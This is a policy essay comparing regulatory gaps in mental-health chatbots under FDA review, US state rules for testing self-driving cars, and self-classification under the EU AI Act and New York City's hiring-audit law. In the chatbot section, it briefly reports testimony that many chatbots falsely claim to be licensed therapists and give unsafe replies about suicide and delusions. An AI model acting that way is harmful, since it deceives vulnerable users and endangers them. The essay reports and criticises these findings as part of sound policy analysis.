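The FDA has not authorised any generative AI product to treat or diagnose a mental health condition. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list of AI devices in September 2026, none for such a product. Moen writes for the maker of a wellness app, but the finding agrees with what the FDA's device chief told an advisory committee in November 2025, when the list had just over 1,200 entries. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way for any condition.

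The psychiatric software that has passed review is much narrower. Moen lists four prescription products cleared since 2024, none of which uses generative AI. One, Motivista, is for negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, in patients who are also under a clinician's care.

Many people ask general chatbots for help with their mental health. In a JAMA Network Open study that Hooper Lundy discusses, McBain and colleagues estimated that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental health advice. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people a week.

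Almost all high-risk conversations happen outside device review, but they are a small fraction of the conversations there. Everyone prescribed Motivista has a serious diagnosis, while most ChatGPT users are asking about something else. The reviewed products may well have a larger share of users at high risk, but far more people in danger use the unreviewed ones. Closing the wellness exclusion would miss most of these people, because general chatbots don't rely on it.

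### Trials, and harms that happen during use

The best evidence that a chatbot can help comes from Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth built for the purpose. Early versions, trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective answers. The researchers then had experts write training conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved substantially in a randomised trial.

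The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it doesn't show how the chatbot would compare with a therapist or a simpler app. Some of the benefit may have come from simply getting attention. Staff also monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when they thought it necessary. The result therefore supports using a purpose-built chatbot under close supervision, but is much weaker evidence for using a general chatbot without supervision. The American Psychiatric Association's representative went further, telling the committee that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI can deliver mental health treatment.

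William Agnew and Desmond Ong, who study language models, told the committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. In their tests, chatbots gave particularly unsafe responses to prompts about delusions and suicide, and they said chatbots had already been linked to real-world harm. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients who had wanted more contact with other people but formed attachments to AI tools instead.

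A test with scripted prompts can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but not how often real users receive or act on them. A case report can show that someone was hurt while using a chatbot, but that person might have been hurt anyway, and may have turned to the chatbot because they were already getting worse.

A list of suicides among chatbot users is weak evidence of whether the chatbot raises or lowers the suicide rate. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot for emotional support, and 15 in every 100,000 would die by suicide each year without it. That is 1,500 deaths, and many of those people would have recent chatbot conversations on their phones. The total would be 1,650 if the chatbot raised the rate by 10% and 1,350 if it lowered the rate by 10%, and in either case reporters could find hundreds of distressing transcripts.

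The content of a transcript can make the causal case much stronger. A chatbot that explains a method of suicide, or talks someone out of calling a relative, has plausibly contributed to any harm that follows. If it misses a hint that a trained therapist would have caught, it has failed to prevent harm. That is a fair criticism of a product sold as therapy, but it is harder to make of a general assistant. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without access to the chatbot, and include the people it helped.

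### Relabelled products and unplanned uses

Device review gives some makers a reason to prefer the wellness label. The head of one small digital health company told the committee that review posed significant financial and regulatory hurdles. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area of products that people use as mental health tools but companies market as something else.

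Ash, a consumer app from Slingshot AI, runs on a model the company built for psychology, but it offers support with stress and relationships, and the company says the app can't diagnose anyone. The company's representative, psychologist Thomas Hull, asked the committee to affirm that such products can remain low risk under existing guidance. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research group, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

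This looks closer to regulatory arbitrage than anything the general chatbot companies have done, but it isn't proof. Many people without a disorder want help with stress, and a company can honestly build a product for them. Evidence of arbitrage would be a company dropping a treatment claim after legal advice without changing the product, or advertising to people who search for depression treatment. The committee's minutes contain no such evidence about Ash.

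Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes a disagreement between the FDA and WHOOP over whether the company's wrist strap fell under the wellness policy. The January revision loosened that policy, so a wristband that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if its maker has validated the readings and doesn't present them as medical.

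People started telling general chatbots such as ChatGPT about medical problems like panic attacks without any company having to relabel its product. Risk can therefore build up outside device review even when no company is trying to avoid review, and stricter policing of wellness claims would do little to reduce that risk. Chatbots that pose as licensed therapists are an exception, because a regulator can act against the false claim whatever the company says its product is for.

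### The committee's advice and a ban in Illinois

The FDA asked its advisory committee about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. Members thought it could reach people sooner, especially in rural areas. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists what they wanted, including a medical evaluation before prescription, a plan for worsening symptoms, and trials with a better comparison than a waiting list. They also wanted developers to count false negatives, meaning crises the software failed to detect.

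The committee was much more worried about selling such a product without a prescription, and most worried about one that would diagnose and treat several conditions by itself. The members gave detailed advice about a kind of product that no company was authorised to sell. The chair had opened the meeting by excluding general chatbots, which millions of people already used.

The FDA followed up in August 2026 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The FDA says the paper isn't guidance and doesn't propose any policy change.

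States moved faster, and Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) names Illinois among several that had taken up the issue. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from providing therapy through AI and limited licensed therapists to using it for supporting tasks such as paperwork. Slingshot stopped offering its app Ash there, and the Associated Press reported that people who tried to download it saw a message saying that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

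Slingshot has an interest in making that argument, but it may be right about the ban's effect. Someone in Illinois who can't download Ash can still open a general chatbot, which may have fewer safeguards for a person in crisis. Others may call a therapist or a friend instead. Comparing young people's use of general chatbots in Illinois and neighbouring states, before and after the ban, would help show which response was more common.

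### Less disclosure in hospital software

Hospital clinicians are about to lose a source of information about software that predicts patient outcomes. Since January 2025, developers of certified electronic health records have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the list covers who built and paid for the tool, the data it learned from, its known limits and how well it performs. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

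HTI-5, a rule the federal health technology office (ONC) finalised on 26 October 2026, removes both duties. Most of it takes effect in late December. It also drops 14 of the 60 criteria for certifying health records and revises seven (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). The proposed version would have dropped 34 (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). Officials argue that a lighter programme will reduce costs for developers and bring in more competitors (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The whole rule is expected to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

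The disclosures applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, and a busy doctor was unlikely to read 31 entries before responding to an alert. But if a developer had trained a score for predicting readmissions mainly on patients over 65, a hospital's safety team could learn that from the disclosures before using the score on a maternity ward.

The change matters most for decision support software that the FDA doesn't review. Congress excluded that software on the condition that clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations, and facts about training data and accuracy help them do so. Hospitals can still demand this information in their contracts. A large hospital system probably has the staff and bargaining power to get it, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the information the developer offers.

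## Self-driving car tests in permissive US states

Makers of health software can avoid device review by describing their products carefully. Developers of self-driving cars have tried a similar approach and can also choose which state to test in. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate how people operate them on public roads. NHTSA had no standard for automated driving when road tests spread in the 2010s, so a developer's duties depended largely on where it tested.

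### Uber leaves California

Uber launched a fleet of self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December 2016. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told it the same day to stop until it had a testing permit, according to Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Uber refused, arguing that the permit rules covered only fully autonomous vehicles and that its technology was closer to the driver aids in ordinary cars (Reed, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*, 2016).

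A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber hadn't marked them as test vehicles. Uber stopped the tests and said it was looking for somewhere to "redeploy these cars" (Schneider (2016), in *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*).

Uber moved its cars to Arizona, where companies didn't have to apply to the state before testing. A 2015 order from the governor required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. The move looks like regulatory arbitrage, since the cars and software stayed the same while the rules became less strict. But Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017, so it could evidently meet that state's conditions when it chose to. By 2018, Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators based in Tempe, near Phoenix.

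### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

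The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It didn't determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, so it relied on the operator to intervene. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

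The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

It listed Uber's practices as contributing causes. The company switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the self-driving system was active. In late 2017 it cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars but removed the person who might have noticed a distracted operator. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, so Uber had good evidence that operators were getting distracted.

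The NTSB also named two other factors: Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor had issued an order requiring a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. The order did not require a similar statement when an operator was in the car, so Uber filed nothing. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 any other developer could still test as Uber had.

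Stricter rules might not have saved Herzberg. California required a trained operator who was either driving or actively monitoring the car, but Uber's own policy already banned phones. Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance, influenced by the Tempe crash, addressed the problem more directly by calling for a second operator, or enhanced training for a single one, in tests above 25 mph. The state had no such guidance when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash. Its permits were voluntary, although all six developers testing there had obtained one by 2019.

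One death can't show that lighter rules raised the crash rate. Suppose Uber had driven three-quarters of its test miles in Arizona and the rest in California, with the same risk per mile in both. If there were one fatal crash, it would have a 75% chance of being in Arizona. Even with an exact mileage figure, a single crash gives a very rough rate. The 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the true rate could be a fortieth of the observed one or more than five times as high. In 2019 the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether any state's testing rules improved safety.

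The crash is better evidence of a gap in oversight. Arizona had no application form that asked how Uber supervised its operators. Such a form would have given the state a chance to question the one-person crew. NHTSA invited developers to submit a safety report but did not require one. Sixteen had done so by the time of the NTSB's report, while 62 held permits to test in California.

### The driver assistance boundary

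Uber's argument to the DMV failed, but it relied on a real distinction between driver assistance and automated driving. With driver assistance, a person remains responsible for driving even if the car steers and brakes. An automated driving system does all of the driving, at least on certain roads or in certain conditions. Engineers use a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, where driver assistance ends at Level 2 and automated driving begins at Level 3.

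California applied its 2016 permit rules to Google's self-driving cars but not to systems like Tesla's Autopilot, according to Business Insider's *Uber caves after DMV gives its self-driving cars the death blow*. The two kinds of car can look similar during a test, with a person in the driver's seat watching software drive. The NTSB treated Uber's car as Level 4 because of what Uber intended the system to become.

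In 2025, state rules still affected how Tesla ran its ride services. In Austin, Tesla began carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Around San Francisco, it put an employee in that seat to supervise the software, so California could treat the vehicles as ordinary cars with drivers, which don't need automated-vehicle permits.

The more lightly regulated category contains the hazard that the NTSB identified in Tempe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising a machine is monotonous and that people come to trust it too much. Uber at least trained its operators for three weeks and could watch them on camera, while a private buyer of a driver assistance system may get no training or monitoring.

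### What companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has collected crash reports under its Standing General Order. The order applies only to the companies it names (106 in May 2026), not to individual owners. It covers crashes on public roads in which the vehicle's driving automation system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives the current reporting deadlines.

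| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, someone taken to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

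If a Tesla with Autopilot on and a driverless Waymo each dent a parked van and nobody is hurt, Waymo must report its crash but Tesla doesn't have to. NHTSA justifies the difference by saying that Waymo's automated system does all the driving.

Companies only have to report the crashes they know about. A robotaxi operator can usually tell from a car's sensors when it has hit something. The maker of a privately owned car may learn of a crash only through a data connection, a complaint or a lawsuit, so the Level 2 figures probably miss more crashes than the robotaxi figures.

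An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 loosened several reporting duties. It gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes (Mayer Brown, 2025). It also added the damage threshold in the last row of the table and ended most duplicate reports. NHTSA wanted fewer reports of minor crashes, particularly those in which another driver hit a stationary automated car.

The change makes trends harder to interpret. If an operator reported fewer crashes in the second half of 2025, its cars may have improved, or its smallest crashes may no longer have been counted. Automated cars may also seem to be at fault in a larger share of crashes, because the new threshold excludes many minor crashes in which they were standing still.

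NHTSA decided in 2026 to keep the crash-reporting order in its current form and asked the White House budget office to renew its approval of the data collection. Companies were still filing reports on crashes in August. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation and had intended to publish a proposal in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, but was still planning one in May 2026.

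### Crash counts without miles

The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven. Several commenters asked NHTSA to change the reporting requirements in 2026, but it declined to add mileage, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare technologies. NHTSA can still ask a company for its mileage during an investigation.

That policy is reasonable for finding a faulty brake, but it leaves the public unable to rank operators. In crash reports for 2021 to 2024, IIHS researchers found 89 crashes involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox that were serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police. Zoox's rate would be 10 crashes per million miles if its cars had driven one million miles, but 0.5 if they had driven 20 million. Only Waymo had published enough mileage for the researchers to calculate a rate.

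The raw reports are also easy to misread in other ways. Waymo records "none" as the operator of a driverless car, whereas Cruise recorded a remote operator. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that a search for "none" in the 2021–2024 data returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Jang also counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Robotaxi companies often tow a car because it can't resume driving itself, so a tow is a poor measure of how bad the crash was. NHTSA also warns that companies have sometimes filed driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

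Jang avoided the mileage problem by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Excluding Waymo gave a similar result, but the remaining sample was very small. This suggests that other operators' cars also rarely hit the vehicle in front, but a company's cars could show the same pattern and still crash far too often.

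### Waymo in Arizona

Arizona's light rules also attracted Waymo, the company with the best published safety record. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before it expanded to San Francisco. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, with more of those miles in Phoenix than in any other city.

The table shows Waymo's own figures beside those from the IIHS study. Waymo counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. IIHS counted all crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would typically report to the police.

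| City | Driverless miles to June 2026, millions | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference, Waymo's figures | Difference, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not studied |
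| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

Waymo had about 52 injury crashes in Phoenix, compared with the roughly 180 that human drivers would have had over the same mileage at the benchmark rate. Across all five cities, Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

Waymo's staff built the benchmark from police records and traffic data for ordinary drivers in the same counties, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raised the injury benchmark because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%.

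Some of Waymo's advantage in injuries probably comes from cars that had no passengers. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car, which leaves fewer people to injure. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Excluding empty driverless cars narrowed that gap by about 42%. But empty cars can't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

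The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* is useful because Waymo didn't write it, although it relies on Waymo's mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) narrowed 1,692 reports to 736 separate crashes on public roads with the automation on, and judged each one from its written description. Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, or about 1.3 per million. Human drivers had about 4.1 per million, based on the totals in Collision Repair Mag.

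The Austin result means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance that would produce two crashes at the average human rate in the study. The San Francisco result is harder to explain. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusted its benchmark towards the busier streets it uses, which may account for some of the difference.

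Waymo's injury crash rates are lower in Phoenix and Austin than in the two Californian cities, but this doesn't show that light rules make cars safer. Phoenix also has the lowest human crash rate in the table, which suggests that its streets are easier to drive on. California's permit system did not prevent a serious accident in San Francisco in 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

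Light state requirements save every developer time and paperwork. A careful company may come for the wide, sunny roads and quick start, while a careless one may come to avoid questions about its operators. Arizona attracted both Waymo and Uber. Without mileage data from the other companies, no one can tell whether Arizona has a larger share of dangerous companies than California does.

### State rules since Tempe

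In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing automated vehicles. The NTSB wanted Arizona to require companies to explain in an application how they would deal with crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. Instead, Arizona passed a law in 2021 with requirements much like those in its 2018 order. Companies running cars with nobody inside must file a statement and a plan for dealing with the police.

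Texas has moved further from its earlier hands-off approach. Under a 2025 law, companies need authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department to carry passengers or goods commercially in vehicles with no human driver. The department can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if a vehicle endangers the public. To qualify, a company mainly has to certify that its vehicles meet conditions such as obeying traffic law and being able to stop safely if the system fails, so the state relies heavily on the company's own assurances.

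Federal rules may replace some of these state rules. NHTSA says it wants to replace an "onerous patchwork" of state laws, and the Trump administration is developing requirements for how automated vehicles drive, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A planned rule listed by the Office of Management and Budget would identify repeatable driving tests and ways to track safety outcomes. The rule could finally give regulators a basis for comparing companies if it includes miles driven.

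The newer state laws still leave a gap for supervised tests. A law like the one in Texas wouldn't have covered Uber's car in Tempe, because the car had an operator and carried no passengers.

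## Self-classification under the EU AI Act and New York City's hiring law

Under self-classification, the regulated party decides whether its own system falls under a law's main requirements. The European Union's AI Act gives that decision to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, in effect gives it to the employer. Uber made a similar decision when it concluded that California's permit rules didn't cover its test cars. The state told the company to stop the same day, but it could see the cars on the street, and software that ranks job applicants is much harder to spot.

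### Leaving the high-risk category

The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is AI in regulated products, such as a component that keeps a medical device safe. The second is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions and border control. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them, among other duties.

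Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a listed system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The examples in the table come from the act's recitals.

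| What the provider intends the system to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sort incoming documents into categories or find duplicate applications |
| Improve the result of work that a person has already completed | Improve the wording of a document someone has drafted |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flag marks that don't fit a teacher's usual grading pattern |
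| Prepare for an assessment that someone else will make | Index, search or translate files |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Nobody has to approve the assessment in advance. An authority that has good reason to doubt it can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. If the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules, the authority can fine it.

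Legislators meant this exemption for harmless tools, whereas surplus lines insurance and Utah's clinical pilots deliberately take difficult or novel cases. If providers apply the test honestly, exempt systems should be safer than those that don't qualify. A concentration of dangerous systems among the exempt ones would therefore be a sign of mistakes or evasion.

### One recruitment tool, tested twice

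Suppose a company sells hospitals software that handles job applications. The first version sorts CVs, references and nursing certificates into separate folders and flags duplicates. Recruitment is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company has to check whether the software qualifies for an exemption. Sorting documents is a narrow procedural task, and the recruiter still reads the same files. The software handles personal data but doesn't evaluate anyone, so it isn't profiling. The company can document its reasoning, register the product and sell it without meeting the high-risk requirements.

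That version could still hurt someone. If it misfiles a certificate, the recruiter may reject a qualified nurse, who will probably never find out why.

In the second version, the company adds a score from 0 to 100 that predicts how well each applicant would do the job, and lists the highest scores first. Predicting someone's job performance from their personal data is profiling, so the company could not successfully argue that the ranking only prepares for an assessment because a recruiter makes the final choice. The ranking also clearly influences the outcome, since a recruiter with 400 applications and 20 interview slots may never open the 300th application.

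Many real products will fall between these two. A version that moves nurses without a current licence to a separate folder may only be checking a date. If it also uses gaps in a CV to guess who is likely to quit, it is evaluating people. The company has a reason to call such a product a filing system, much as makers of health software have a reason to call theirs "wellness" products.

A customer can also turn an exempt system into a high-risk one. Classification under the act depends on a system's intended purpose, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a hospital adapts an exempt sorting tool to rank applicants, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The original company must normally give the hospital technical documentation and access, unless it had clearly specified that its product was not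 to be changed into a high-risk system. A vendor can put that sentence in every manual at no cost, so the hospital could end up responsible for software it cannot assess.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed in registration

The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, would have ended registration for systems that providers classify as not high-risk, removing the public record of these exemptions. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that negotiators rejected this change.

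The adopted EU text describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It also deletes two items from the entry, the short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk and the list of member states where the system is available. The entry still lists the provider, the system, its intended purpose and the condition it meets, and states whether the system remains on the market.

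The hospital sorter might now be listed as a tool that organises job applications and performs a narrow procedural task. A company that had wrongly exempted its ranking tool could list it as one that organises job applications and prepares for an assessment. The deleted summary would have required that company to explain publicly why ranking people wasn't profiling. An authority can still request the full assessment, but it has less information for deciding which companies to ask. And because entries no longer list countries, an official in Portugal can't tell from the database which tools are on sale there.

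This looks like a poor trade, because the provider has to write the full assessment anyway and summarizing it would take little extra work.

The register has other gaps. A company that decides its product isn't a recruitment tool has nothing to register, and systems for policing, migration and border control go in a section that the public can't see. The Commission must delete any of the four conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. But that evidence will exist only if someone compares what exempt systems do with what their providers wrote about them.

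The Digital Omnibus handled classification better for AI in regulated products. Under it, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so classification again depends partly on the provider's description. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control doesn't count as a safety component. But a system whose failure would endanger health or safety does count, whatever the provider intended. For example, software that sends lifts to busy floors to reduce waiting times is for convenience, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could open the doors between floors.

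### Later dates and systems already on sale

The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties. The EU explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 6 is in the postponed part of the act, so the duties to document and register an exemption probably won't have much practical effect before December 2027 either, and there is no real record yet of how providers use the exemption. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendment more cosmetic than real and thinks it mainly bought time. Raposo objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could object to the delay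 just as strongly.

Private-sector systems that go on sale before the new dates can avoid the high-risk duties long after those dates, because the act applies to them only if their design later changes significantly. Its outright prohibitions apply regardless. The amendment clarifies that this exemption covers a type and model of system, so selling one unit before the deadline exempts every later copy.

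If the company sells its first ranking tool on 1 November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new private hospitals in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launches an identical tool on 10 December 2027 must meet them from the start. Companies therefore have a reason to rush products to market in the autumn of 2027. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems don't change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the act takes full effect, but some private systems may remain outside the high-risk rules after that.

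It is hard to predict how long this protection will last. The act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", a change that the provider didn't plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Many older systems will never have had a conformity assessment, so it's unclear what would count as planned. Software companies update their products often, and many will probably make a substantial modification within a few years. Others might put off a redesign that would make a tool fairer, because it would trigger the high-risk duties. Since these older systems apparently don't have to be registered in the EU database, authorities may not know how many there are.

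### New York lets employers decide

Local Law 144 is a better source of evidence because it has applied since July 2023. It made New York City the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences between racial groups and between men and women. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

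According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the main study of New York City's hiring law, the law covers a software-generated score or ranking only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including people's judgment.

Suppose two employers buy the same ranking tool. The first bases 40% of each hiring decision on the tool's score, 30% on a recruiter's reading of the CV and 30% on an interview. The second gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each. If neither lets the score overrule people, only the first needs an audit under New York City's law, although the software may be equally biased at both. Under the AI Act, the tool would be high-risk at both employers because it profiles applicants.

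Applicants can't see those weights, so they can't know whether to complain. Yet the study found that enforcement depended on complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which the law had given no power to investigate on its own initiative. Applicants can't sue under the law either. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The search for 391 employers' audits

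For *Null Compliance*, researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for the required documents in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
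| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, had found public results from just five companies soon after the law took effect. The total was still only about 25 in September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), and the city had taken no enforcement action.

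The 5% can't be read as a compliance rate because nobody knows how many of the 267 employers used covered tools. Compliance with the audit rule was 100% if only the 14 employers with audits and open New York jobs used them, but 10% if 140 employers did. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered and don't have to tell the city when they decide they aren't.

*Null Compliance* uses its title term for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer complied with the law or broke it. If they can't find an audit or notice on an employer's website, there are several possible explanations, and only some involve a breach. The employer might not use an automated hiring tool, or might have concluded that its tool isn't covered. It might have sent the notice by email or put the documents somewhere hard to find. It might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an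 auditor, or have paid for an audit and kept it private.

The researchers asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. That may be true for most of them, but the researchers couldn't check. Some employers posted statements that they didn't rely solely on automated tools. That isn't enough to exempt them, because the law also covers a score that counts for more than any other factor. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

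The students searched without submitting applications, so they couldn't see notices that arrive only after someone applies. Employers' replies revealed two audits that the students had missed. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and firms that hire warehouse or restaurant workers may behave differently.

Columbia News Service reported that the law had deterred some employers from using the tools at all. One company told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using them only for jobs based in New York, so it still used them on applicants elsewhere, whom the law does not protect. New Yorkers who apply to that company may or may not be better off, because no law requires employers to publish how biased their human recruiters are.

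### Why the published audits look so good

The audits report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67 (20 divided by 30). Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't ban tools with ratios below 0.8.

Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but people in the auditing industry said in interviews for a companion study that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered system and then didn't publish it. Another employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't answer the researchers' questions and may simply have stopped using the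 tool.

Companies have a good reason to hide bad results, because a poor ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the fine for not publishing the results. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single violation would be at most $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't say whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

Selective publication can make a market look much safer than it is. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If the other 60 all publish their results but only two of the 40 do, about 3% of the published audits show a problem, compared with 40% of all the audits.

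This is some evidence that the more biased tools are concentrated among those without a published audit, but it is fairly weak because it rests on interviews and one withdrawn document. The employers without a published audit also include both those that used the discretion the law gives them and those that broke the law.

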